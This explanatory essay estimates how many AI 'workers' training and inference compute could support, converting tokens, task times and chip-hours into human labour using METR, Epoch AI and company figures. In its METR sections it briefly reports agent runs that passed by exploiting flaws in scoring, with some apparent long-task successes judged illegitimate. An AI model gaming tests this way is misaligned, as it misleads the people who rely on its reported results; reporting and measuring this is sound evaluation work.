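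Counting only pretraining tokens underestimates how many worker-years the training compute could provide, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. A forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that the largest models of late 2025 may have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That would double the worker-years but not the number of copies that could run at once, because the extra computation also takes extra time on the chips. The pretraining tokens and pretraining time are enough to estimate the number of copies.

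### The formula with recent models

SK Telecom has published the figures the formula needs for A.X K2: 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens and a planned 70 days of training. The table assumes 90 days for DeepSeek's two models, in line with *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which notes that training runs can take three months or more. If DeepSeek needed only 45 days, its chips could run twice as many copies. Every worker in the table processes 10 tokens per second around the clock. This is slightly faster than the thinking speed Steinhardt uses, so the table's figures for GPT-3 are lower than his.

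| Model | Training tokens | Training time | Worker-years | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 35 days | 2,900 | 30,000 |
| GPT-4 (Davidson's assumptions) | 10 trillion | 115 days | 95,000 | 300,000 |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 70 days | 78,000 | 410,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 90 days (assumed) | 300,000 | 1.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 90 days (assumed) | 310,000 | 1.3 million |

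SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. To run 410,000 copies, each chip would have to process about 7,900 tokens per second. This estimate assumes that chips do as much useful work when running a model as when training it, which is often too optimistic. The training plan implies that the chips would average about 23% of their 16-bit peak. If they reached only 10% when running the model, the number of copies would fall to about 175,000. The chips would also need enough memory for every copy's context.

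The table counts the tokens a worker reads as well as those it writes. If each worker wrote 10 tokens per second and read eight times as many, the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall from 1.3 million to about 140,000.

### Amodei's "millions of instances"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a larger estimate in October 2024. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said that number matched the size of computing clusters expected by about 2027. He based the speed on existing models, which could read a page of text in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the estimate.

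One million instances running at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people thinking around the clock, and at 100 times human speed, the work of 100 million. If human speed is 10 tokens per second, matching 10 million people requires 100 million tokens per second. To generate that many on the chips from a 90-day training run, a developer would have to train the model on about 260 trillion tokens, eight times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Larger clusters wouldn't be enough if developers used them to train proportionally larger models on the same amount of data.

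The computers used for the largest training runs may already be able to run close to Amodei's lower figure, though. xAI hasn't published how many active parameters Grok 4 has, but its training compute allows a rough estimate. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if spread over 90 days. That would run about 11 million workers at human speed if the model had 300 billion active parameters, or 3 million if it had 1 trillion. Running 100 million would take a model that needed much less compute to run, or many more chips.

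More training doesn't guarantee better workers, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, count all of a developer's computing power instead of one training cluster. They also arrive at millions, estimating that it could support the equivalent of at least that many top human researchers if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

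In the 2026 essay, Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that can take ten actions for every one of ours. If the 50 million already accounts for the AI's speed, for example as 5 million instances at ten times human speed, then multiplying by ten would count the speed twice. If it doesn't, the country does the work of 500 million people. Amodei offers the number as part of an analogy about risk, so readers shouldn't rely on it much as a forecast.

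### Models that think for longer

All these estimates assume that a human-level AI would need about as many tokens as a person's thoughts contain. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by having them reason at length before answering, which takes more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports, for example, that Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning problems if it can think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this trend would reduce the number of copies that could run when a new model was ready, and cited Amodei's "millions" as an example of an estimate it would lower.

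*GATE* cites an estimate that developers can make up for less training by using 100 to 1 million times as much computation at inference, depending on the task. If a worker needed 100 times as many tokens, the chips that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro could run about 13,000 copies instead of 1.3 million, and if it needed a million times as many, they could run only one.

Ord thought that running one of the first human-level systems might even cost more than a person's wages. A developer would then have little reason to rent more chips to run as many copies as possible, and researchers could study the systems before they had much effect on the economy.

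## How much human work do the tokens AI produces amount to?

Training runs show how many copies a company could run, but the text AI systems already produce can also be converted into a number of workers. This means choosing a rate at which a person "produces" tokens and dividing the AI's output by it. If a person produces 240,000 tokens in a working day, a company whose models produce 240 billion a day matches a million people, at least in volume of text.

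People don't produce tokens, so a human token rate has to be based on something they do, such as thinking, reading or typing. Published token totals for AI usually combine the text that models write with the much larger amount they read. Together, the choice of human rate and the choice of whether to count what models read can change the answer more than a hundredfold.

### How fast does a person produce tokens?

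The most common way to convert tokens into human work is to assume that people think at 380 words a minute, as Steinhardt and Epoch AI do. Steinhardt took this figure from Korba's research on inner speech, and preferred it partly because it was close to reading and listening speeds. At that rate, eight hours of thinking comes to about 240,000 tokens.

The usual figure for how fast adults read English non-fiction is 238 words a minute, from a 2019 analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert that pooled 190 studies. The figure for typing, 52 words a minute, comes from a 2018 study by Dhakal and colleagues, who recorded 168,000 volunteers in an online typing test. The volunteers were copying sentences, and most people write more slowly when they have to decide what to say.

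Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens a minute and Davidson assumed 10 tokens a second, both round numbers. Aschenbrenner's figure and the 380-word figure are both meant to represent inner speech, but Aschenbrenner's is only a fifth as large.

| Rate | Tokens per minute | Tokens in eight hours | People matched by 1 million AI tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing (52 words per minute) | 69 | 33,000 | 2.6 million |
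| Aschenbrenner's internal monologue | 100 | 48,000 | 1.8 million |
| Reading (238 words per minute) | 317 | 152,000 | 570,000 |
| Thinking (380 words per minute) | 507 | 240,000 | 360,000 |
| Davidson's allowance (10 tokens per second) | 600 | 288,000 | 300,000 |

The last column compares AI that runs all day with people who work eight hours a day, seven days a week. The rates differ by a factor of nine from the top of the table to the bottom. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but would need a 40-hour week at Aschenbrenner's rate.

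Other reasonable choices would widen the range. Korba found that people think in flashes of a few words, which would run to about 4,200 words a minute if written out as full sentences. At that rate, a million tokens per second matches only 32,000 people. Thompson (2026), a commentator who tracks the output of AI models, estimates that an average person speaks about 13,000 words a day and writes another 3,000. That is about 21,000 tokens, so a million tokens per second would match the speech and writing of 4 million people.

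### Why no rate is right

Korba's two figures differ elevenfold because one counts the words that pass through someone's head and the other counts the words in the sentences needed to explain the same thinking. A language model does much of its reasoning by writing it out, which is closer to the second. But some useful thinking involves no words. An architect can picture a staircase and see that it won't fit, while a model might write a page of measurements to reach the same conclusion.

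Models also write out steps that a person would skip. According to Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*, reasoning models lengthened answers from hundreds of tokens to, in some cases, tens of thousands. Thompson puts the increase at 10 to 40 times per query, and reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens per request as the model before it. If workers were counted by tokens, a company that moved all its users to such a model would appear to have 17 times as many workers as before, even though it was answering the same questions. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use AI or what they get from it.

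A token is worth far more in some tasks than in others. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote 130 billion tokens, which is about 2,200 years of thinking for a person at 240,000 tokens a day and 250 days a year. Google's models probably write that many every 15 minutes, and much of their output is summaries of search results.

Any rate is therefore a convention. The conversions below use 240,000 tokens a day because that rate has at least some research behind it and makes the results comparable with Steinhardt's and Epoch's. Using Aschenbrenner's rate instead would multiply the results by five.

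### Converting the world's tokens

In May 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its models were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or 104 trillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, this corresponds to about 430 million workers, more than three times the number of full-time workers in the United States. Epoch AI reported the same month that the newsletter Exponential View had estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 5 billion tokens a second, equivalent to 1.8 billion workers, or half of the world's working population.

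These totals almost certainly include input tokens, which models read. To estimate how many tokens Google's models generated, Epoch assumed eight input tokens for every output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens a second. Counting only output lowers the estimate for Google from 430 million workers to 48 million, and the estimate for all providers from 1.8 billion to 200 million.

The ratio of eight input tokens to one output token comes from software developers' requests. OpenRouter, a service that passes these requests on to hundreds of models, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic for a16z's *State of AI*. The average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, which Epoch rounded up to 8,000 and 1,000. Google's users may behave differently, since many see a short summary above their search results. Thompson assumes a ratio of three to one,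 which would give Google 108 million workers. Epoch uses 25 to one for coding agents, which would give 17 million.

More recent figures are higher. Google's total includes requests that other companies' software sends directly to its models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that these requests reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier and 19 billion when Alphabet announced the 3.2 quadrillion total. If the rest of Google's traffic grew at the same pace, the company was processing about 2 billion tokens a second by the autumn.

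The figures for China have grown even faster. Chinese models were handling more than 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That is 5.8 billion a second, more than Exponential View's total for the whole world a few months earlier. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) attributes the same figure, for July, to a Tencent executive.

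| Traffic | Tokens per second | Workers, counting all tokens | Workers, counting output only (8:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 430 million | 48 million |
| Google, autumn 2026 (extrapolated) | 2 billion | 720 million | 80 million |
| All providers, early 2026 | 5 billion | 1.8 billion | 200 million |
| China, June 2026 | 5.8 billion | 2.1 billion | 230 million |

The Chinese total is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) reported just over 140 trillion tokens a day in March, so the total would have had to grow about 3.6-fold in three months. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, said that its Doubao models reached 180 trillion a day in June after growing more than tenfold in a year. At that pace, Doubao would have been processing about 100 trillion a day in March. The rest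 of the Chinese total would then have grown from about 40 trillion to 320 trillion in the same three months. That could have happened, since coding agents were spreading quickly, but it seems more likely that the two national totals covered different services.

Some of these tokens aren't text. *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 on ByteDance's announcement, lists video generation among the causes of Doubao's growth, along with coding and agents. Video models divide moving images into tokens, and comparing those tokens with words per minute makes no sense.

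Still, China and Google together were probably processing about 7 billion tokens a second by the middle of 2026, not counting OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else. Epoch found that Google's traffic and Exponential View's total were both growing about tenfold a year. If the world's total kept growing at that rate, it passed 20 billion tokens a second by December. Counting every token, that would amount to 7 billion workers, twice the number of human workers.

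### Reading and rereading

Counting only output leaves out the work of reading. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether anything in 100,000 words of contracts would let a supplier raise its prices, and the model replies in 200 words. A person would need seven hours just to read the contracts, but an output-only count would put the model's work at about half a minute of thinking.

On the other hand, models process a lot of text that no person would read. A search summary may draw on ten web pages when the user would have glanced at one. Agents are a more extreme case because they process the same text repeatedly. At each step, an agent's software sends the model everything in the session so far, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and its earlier messages.

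If an agent opens 50,000 tokens of code and then takes 100 steps, writing 500 tokens at each, it writes 50,000 tokens in total. But at each step it also sends the model the original code and a growing record of its own work, so its input adds up to about 7.5 million tokens. The agent has done 31 days of human work if we count both input and output, but less than two hours if we count only output.

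Providers save the KV cache from each step and reload it at the next instead of recomputing all that text, so the repeated part, known as cached tokens, costs much less to process than new input. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, ByteDance charges 30 yuan per million output tokens, 6 yuan per million input tokens and 1.2 yuan per million cached input tokens. A total that counts all three equally therefore combines tokens whose prices differ by up to 25 times.

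For coding agents, cached tokens can make up nearly all of the total. *State of AI coding spend*, an analysis of usage data that 800 developers submitted, found that 94.8% of their tokens were cached and only about 0.2% were output. The agents reread 406 tokens for each one they wrote. Developers who volunteer their usage data are probably heavier users than most, but we would expect the same pattern from any agent that takes many steps in a long session.

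One very heavy user's bill shows how much this matters. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 instances of its coding agent Codex on an open-source project for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, worth $1.3 million at OpenAI's usual prices, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. At 240,000 tokens per person per day, that would equal the work of 84,000 people.

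That can't be right, because each instance would have to produce about 2,300 tokens a second, and Epoch found that the leading models wrote roughly 30 to 60 a second in the spring of 2026. Nearly all of Steinberger's tokens must have been input. If output made up the same share of his agents' tokens as it did for the 800 developers' agents, his agents wrote as much as about 200 people, or two per instance. The monthly cost per worker then rises by the same factor, from $16 to about $6,500, which is in the range of an actual salary.

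### Use inside companies

Companies' own staff are some of the heaviest users of AI. Epoch AI reported that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month in 2026, or about 24 million per employee per day. Here are three ways to convert that into workers:

| What counts | Workers | Workers per Meta employee |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.3 million | 98 |
| Output, at 25 input tokens to one | 320,000 | 4 |
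| Output, at the 800 developers' ratio | 19,000 | 0.2 |

The middle row uses the ratio Epoch chose for Meta, but the bottom row may be more accurate if most of the tokens came from long coding sessions. We can't work out from the total alone whether each employee had the equivalent of four assistants or a fifth of one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day each. At Steinberger's average price of about $2.16 per million tokens, $600 buys about 280 million tokens. That is equivalent to nearly 1,200 people if we count all tokens, or about three if we count only output tokens, using the 800 developers' ratio.

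OpenAI also found that for every eight-hour day its research staff worked, agents ran for a total of about 25 hours, or 3.1 times as long. As recently as May, the agents' total had been lower than the staff's. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much work they did.

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This pace can't last long, because twelve more doublings would raise the median researcher's spending from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day.

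Spending can also rise without any increase in the work done. OpenAI's chart shows median spending rising from around $150 a day in July to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that the jump began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a higher price per token may explain part of it. The rest could come from longer sessions, which involve more rereading, or from researchers running more agents at once, and only some of that would be extra labour.

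### How much of this is labour?

Customer spending gives a rough check. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* cites an Exponential View estimate that customers spent about $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. If the 40 quadrillion tokens cover the same quarter, the average price was 75 cents per million tokens, and the 1.8 billion workers would have earned 18 cents a day each. Counting only output tokens, 200 million workers would have earned about $1.60 a day each.

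Most of these tokens can't have been replacing skilled work at a rate of one day per 240,000 tokens. If they had been, employers could have bought a full day of skilled work for $1.60, and they would have kept buying until the price rose or there was nothing left to do, which hasn't happened. The low price itself doesn't prove that the work was worth little, because competition can push prices far below what customers would pay, and many people use AI for free.

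The volume of text is a poor measure of work even among people. A telephone salesperson may say ten times as many words in a day as a surgeon without doing ten times as much work. Thompson estimates that all the people in the world speak and write about 176 trillion tokens a day. Assuming eight input tokens for each output token, the models in China and at Google were writing more than a third as many by mid-2026. But most of what people say isn't work, and AI was clearly not doing a third of the world's work.

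The conversion is more useful for estimating capacity. If a future model could do a whole job with 240,000 output tokens a day, and cost no more per token than today's models, then the computers that handled the world's AI traffic in early 2026 could have supported about 200 million such workers. Both conditions are uncertain. Much of today's traffic goes to small, cheap models, and a model that could do a whole job might well cost more per token.

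OpenAI's report gives a better idea of how far agents are from meeting the first condition. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a researcher to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its usage figures suggest, because researchers will spend more of their time on the parts that agents can't do.

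The report also describes a case where agents do seem to have replaced human work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could spend the time improving its systems. The hours those teams got back were labour that AI had taken over, regardless of how many tokens it used.

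## How many AI workers do completed tasks imply?

A more direct way to convert computing power into labour is to divide the computing power an AI system uses to finish a set of tasks by the time people take to do them. If a task takes people two hours and a model uses 400,000 tokens to finish it, the model uses 200,000 tokens per hour of human work. A company whose models produce 1 billion tokens an hour could then do 5,000 hours of human work every hour. This method needs no assumption about how fast people think or how much computation a brain does, but it does need reliable data on how long people take to do many tasks. The two best-known estimates both took this data from METR.

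### How METR times people and scores models

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or from people who tested the task.

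Each model attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs that passed only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 this "time horizon" is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

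Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model well, and many of the human times for those tasks were guesses. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

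A longer horizon means AI can do a wider range of work, but it doesn't show how many AI workers could do that work at once. To estimate that, we also need the number of tokens the model used. METR doesn't publish exact running times, though it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Epoch AI's 7 million workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI combined METR's tasks with an estimate of how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day. It estimated the tokens in two ways:

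- **From computing power.** OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5, that is 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.
- **From usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for other companies' software brings the total to 20 trillion.

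A mixture of the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers then depends on how many tokens make up one person's eight-hour day:

| Basis for one day's work | Tokens per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, at 100,000 tokens per human hour | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, at 1 million tokens per human hour | 8 million | 2.4 million |

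Epoch combined the two approaches because the amount of work done per token varies so much between tasks. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The 80 million estimate seems to have had little effect on this median. The geometric midpoint of the range from METR's tasks is about 7.5 million, so the tasks alone would have given nearly the same answer. Weighting the two approaches equally, by taking the geometric mean of 7.5 million and 80 million, would give about 24 million.

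Two other statements in the post don't match the figure of 7 million workers. Epoch AI published the post with a subtitle that refers to "tens of millions" of digital workers, and the text puts the estimate at about 500 times one based on the brain. But 7 million is only 60 times the brain method's 116,000, or 20 times if both counts are based on an eight-hour day. An estimate 500 times higher would be 58 million, which would also fit the subtitle. Both statements may therefore come from an earlier version of the calculation, and 7 million is the figure that matches the task data.

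OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents supplied 11.5 million H100-hours a day, and the estimated 7 million people would do 56 million hours of work in an eight-hour day. Doing the equivalent of an hour of human work therefore took about 0.2 H100-hours, or between 0.06 and 0.6 across the range from METR's tasks.

### Half an H100-hour per hour of expert work

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from prices instead of tokens. The calculation has four steps:

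- On METR's tasks, $80 of AI use did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour.
- Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so an hour of expert work took about half an H100-hour.
- Nvidia's chips amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million hours of expert work every hour.
- The world has about 1 billion knowledge workers, so AI could add only about 1% to their number.

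The second step depends heavily on the price of a chip. Milkweed's figures imply $12 an hour for an H100, but companies with long-term contracts paid closer to $2. At $2, the $6 of AI use needed for an hour of expert work would rent three H100-hours, and the number of workers would fall from 8 million to 1.3 million. But the price of AI use also has to cover the developer's staff, research and profit. If only a third of the $6 went on chips at $2 an hour, an hour of expert work would take one H100-hour, twice Milkweed's figure.

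Because they work around the clock, the 8 million AI workers would do as much work as 35 million full-time employees. The chips could therefore have added about 3.5% to the world's knowledge work, or about 1.8% if each hour of expert work took one H100-hour. Either figure supports Milkweed's conclusion that chips were scarce compared with the amount of office work in the world.

Milkweed's figure of half an H100-hour is within the range that Epoch's estimate implies. Both rely on METR's tasks, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had used different tasks.

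Milkweed also quotes token counts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR includes in its suite. In an average eight-hour run, agents wrote about 499,000 tokens and read about 29 million, at a cost of $123. The researchers paid human experts an average of about $1,855. If one run did a day's human work, each hour of that work took 62,000 tokens of writing, or 3.7 million tokens including reading. Epoch's range of 100,000 to 1 million lies between these two figures. If OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day were all output, they would support 38 million workers who each wrote as much in a day as a RE-Bench agent wrote in a run. If the 19 trillion included everything the models read, the total would support only 640,000 workers.

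The lower figure is probably too low, because most of what agents read is cached text, which takes little computation. But the eight hours are the agents' running time, and an agent can do less than eight hours' worth of human work in that time.

The same confusion can arise with newer models. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. That figure is the cost of running one agent for an hour, at 33 tokens a second and $50 per million tokens. If the agent works three times as fast as a person, work that would take a person an hour costs $2. If the agent spends the hour on an approach that fails, the $6 is spent without completing any work.

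### Two very large software projects

METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to days, but some of the jobs that companies gave to AI agents in 2026 would have taken people years. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. One engineer, with a team's support, led most of the work, which took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer estimated the AI cost at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

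A team of five working for one year puts in 10,000 hours, and a team of ten working for two years puts in 40,000. The AI use therefore cost between $3 and $12 per hour of human work it replaced, close to the figures from much shorter tasks:

| Work | Cost of AI use per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks with GPT-5, according to Epoch AI | $1–$10 |
| METR's tasks, according to Milkweed | $6 |
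| RE-Bench, if an eight-hour run does a day's work | $15 |
| GitHub's rewrite, for teams of five to ten | $3–$12 |

An OpenAI study of tasks from a range of professions suggests a lower cost. According to Fortune's *OpenAI study suggests AI may be about to eclipse human expertise* (2025), the best models were about 100 times cheaper than industry experts. At that ratio, an hour's work by an expert who charges $100 an hour would cost about $1 with AI. The comparison leaves out the cost of supervising the AI, revising its work and fitting the results into a real workplace.

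Supervision was a large part of the cost at GitHub. Three and a half months of one engineer's time is about 580 hours, or $58,000 at $100 an hour, which would add about 50% to the AI bill before counting the rest of the team. The "year or two" a team would have needed for the same rewrite is one person's estimate, and large software projects often take longer than people expect. If this one would have taken four years, the AI use cost even less per hour of human work.

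GitHub's bill implies fewer workers than Epoch's method. If the whole $120,000 had paid for chips at $2 an hour, it would have rented 60,000 H100-hours, or about 23 H100s running throughout the project. Those chips would have done the work of 17 to 69 full-time people, or about 0.7 to 3 per chip. At that rate, the 480,000 chips in Epoch's estimate could run between 350,000 and 1.4 million full-time workers. Epoch's own figure is 7 million, or about 10 million if a full-time year is counted as 2,000 hours, as it is here. Part of the gap must come from the AI provider's other costs and profit, which GitHub's bill also covered. If chips were a third of the bill, the range would rise to between 1 million and 4 million workers.

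The other project was Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. If a programmer could convert 200 lines a day, the job would take one person nearly 2,700 working days, so finishing it in 11 days would take more than 240 programmers. In practice, 240 programmers probably couldn't have done it that quickly, because most of them would first have had to learn how Bun worked.

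We can't work out how many workers each chip could support from the 11 days alone, because the port would have taken the same time whether the agents needed 20 chips or 2,000. To use the port in the same way as GitHub's rewrite, we would need to divide the human hours by the computing power Claude used.

Both projects rebuilt software that already existed. The old program showed what the new one had to do, and engineers could run the two side by side to find mistakes. A team designing a new product has no earlier program to work from, so an AI might need many more tokens for each hour of that team's work.

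### Failed attempts and human checking

Conversions based only on successful runs leave out the tokens used in failed ones. If half of all attempts fail and a failure uses as many tokens as a success, each completed task takes twice as much computing power, and Epoch's estimate falls from 7 million workers to 3.5 million.

Someone also has to check which attempts failed. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, checking an hour-long task that needs two attempts takes a person 12 minutes. At $100 an hour, this costs $20, compared with $12 for the two attempts at Milkweed's price. Those 3.5 million AI workers would need 700,000 people to check their work. For jobs like these, a shortage of qualified people might limit the number of AI workers before a shortage of chips did.

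A company could reduce failures by giving agents shorter tasks, but the tasks would have to be much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in early 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. It also reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If an employer counted those as finished work, it would overestimate the size of its AI workforce and find the mistakes later.

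People fail too, though, and METR leaves their failed attempts out of its human times, so counting only the AI's failures would make the comparison unfair. If half of the human attempts also failed, and took as long as the successful ones, the two corrections would cancel and the estimate would return to 7 million.

### Are the tasks like real jobs?

METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If an employee who already knew the project could do that task in 40 minutes, 7 million AI workers would do the work of 7 million new hires but only 2.3 million experienced employees.

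An hour of human time also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Epoch multiplies the tokens for an hour's work by eight to estimate a day's, and this result is a reason to be careful about that estimate. The study measured success, not token use, but a full day's task might need more than eight times as many tokens as an hour's, because an agent on a longer task has more chances to go wrong and more of its own work to reread.

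The bigger difference is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Its November 2026 update included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The method can't estimate how many AI workers could design those tests, because there are no successful attempts whose tokens we could count.

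Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI agents perform far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that a METR-style horizon at 80% reliability would have been 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam's figures for internal company work imply that agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if the true gap were a tenth as large, benchmarks would greatly overstate how much of a researcher's day an agent can take over reliably.

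OpenAI describes the same kind of work more favourably. It says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These accounts are compatible, because an agent can finish some tasks that take days while often failing at vaguer ones that take half an hour.

Epoch replies to such objections that its estimate covers only tasks AI can already do, so the failure to design useful tests doesn't count against the estimate. Epoch expects the calculation to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more, at least as a lower bound on AI's economic effects, since AI will also do some things that no person could.

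This seems to answer the objection that real jobs are broader than the benchmark. But GPT-5 sometimes fails even at tasks it can do, so failures and checking still have to be counted. Nor does this show that 7 million is a good estimate for a future AI that can do every part of a job, since the tasks that models learn first may well be those that need the fewest tokens. If the remaining tasks needed ten times as many tokens per hour of human work, OpenAI's 2025 chips could run only 700,000 workers on them.

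## How does hardware trade the number of copies against their speed?

Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by the FLOP/s one worker needs accounts only for arithmetic. The chip also has to fetch the model's parameters and each instance's context from memory, and while the model is generating text, this often takes longer than the arithmetic. How much longer depends on how many instances share the chip, how much text each one is working with and how fast each has to run. The same hardware can therefore run many slow copies or a few fast ones, and the two setups do different total amounts of work.

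### Reading and writing use a chip differently

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, and arithmetic takes up most of the time. During decoding, the model writes its answer and has to finish each token before starting the next, so the chip has to load the parameters again for every token.

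*How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a small model with about 270 million parameters, which take up 0.5 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia A100 chip needs 330 microseconds to load the parameters but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so its processors are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip serves 256 requests together, it loads the parameters once for all of them. Loading and other memory traffic then take 350 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes 400. The chip produces 256 tokens in only slightly more time than it took to produce one.

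Sharing the loading in this way is called batching, and it stops helping once arithmetic takes as long as loading. Beyond that point, extra requests slow every request down without raising total output. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil 2025, Epoch AI) gives a formula for the batch size at which this happens, using a simple model of inference with short prompts. The batch size equals bytes per parameter times the chip's FLOP/s, divided by twice its memory bandwidth. For an H100 with two-byte parameters, this is about 300, whatever the language model's size.

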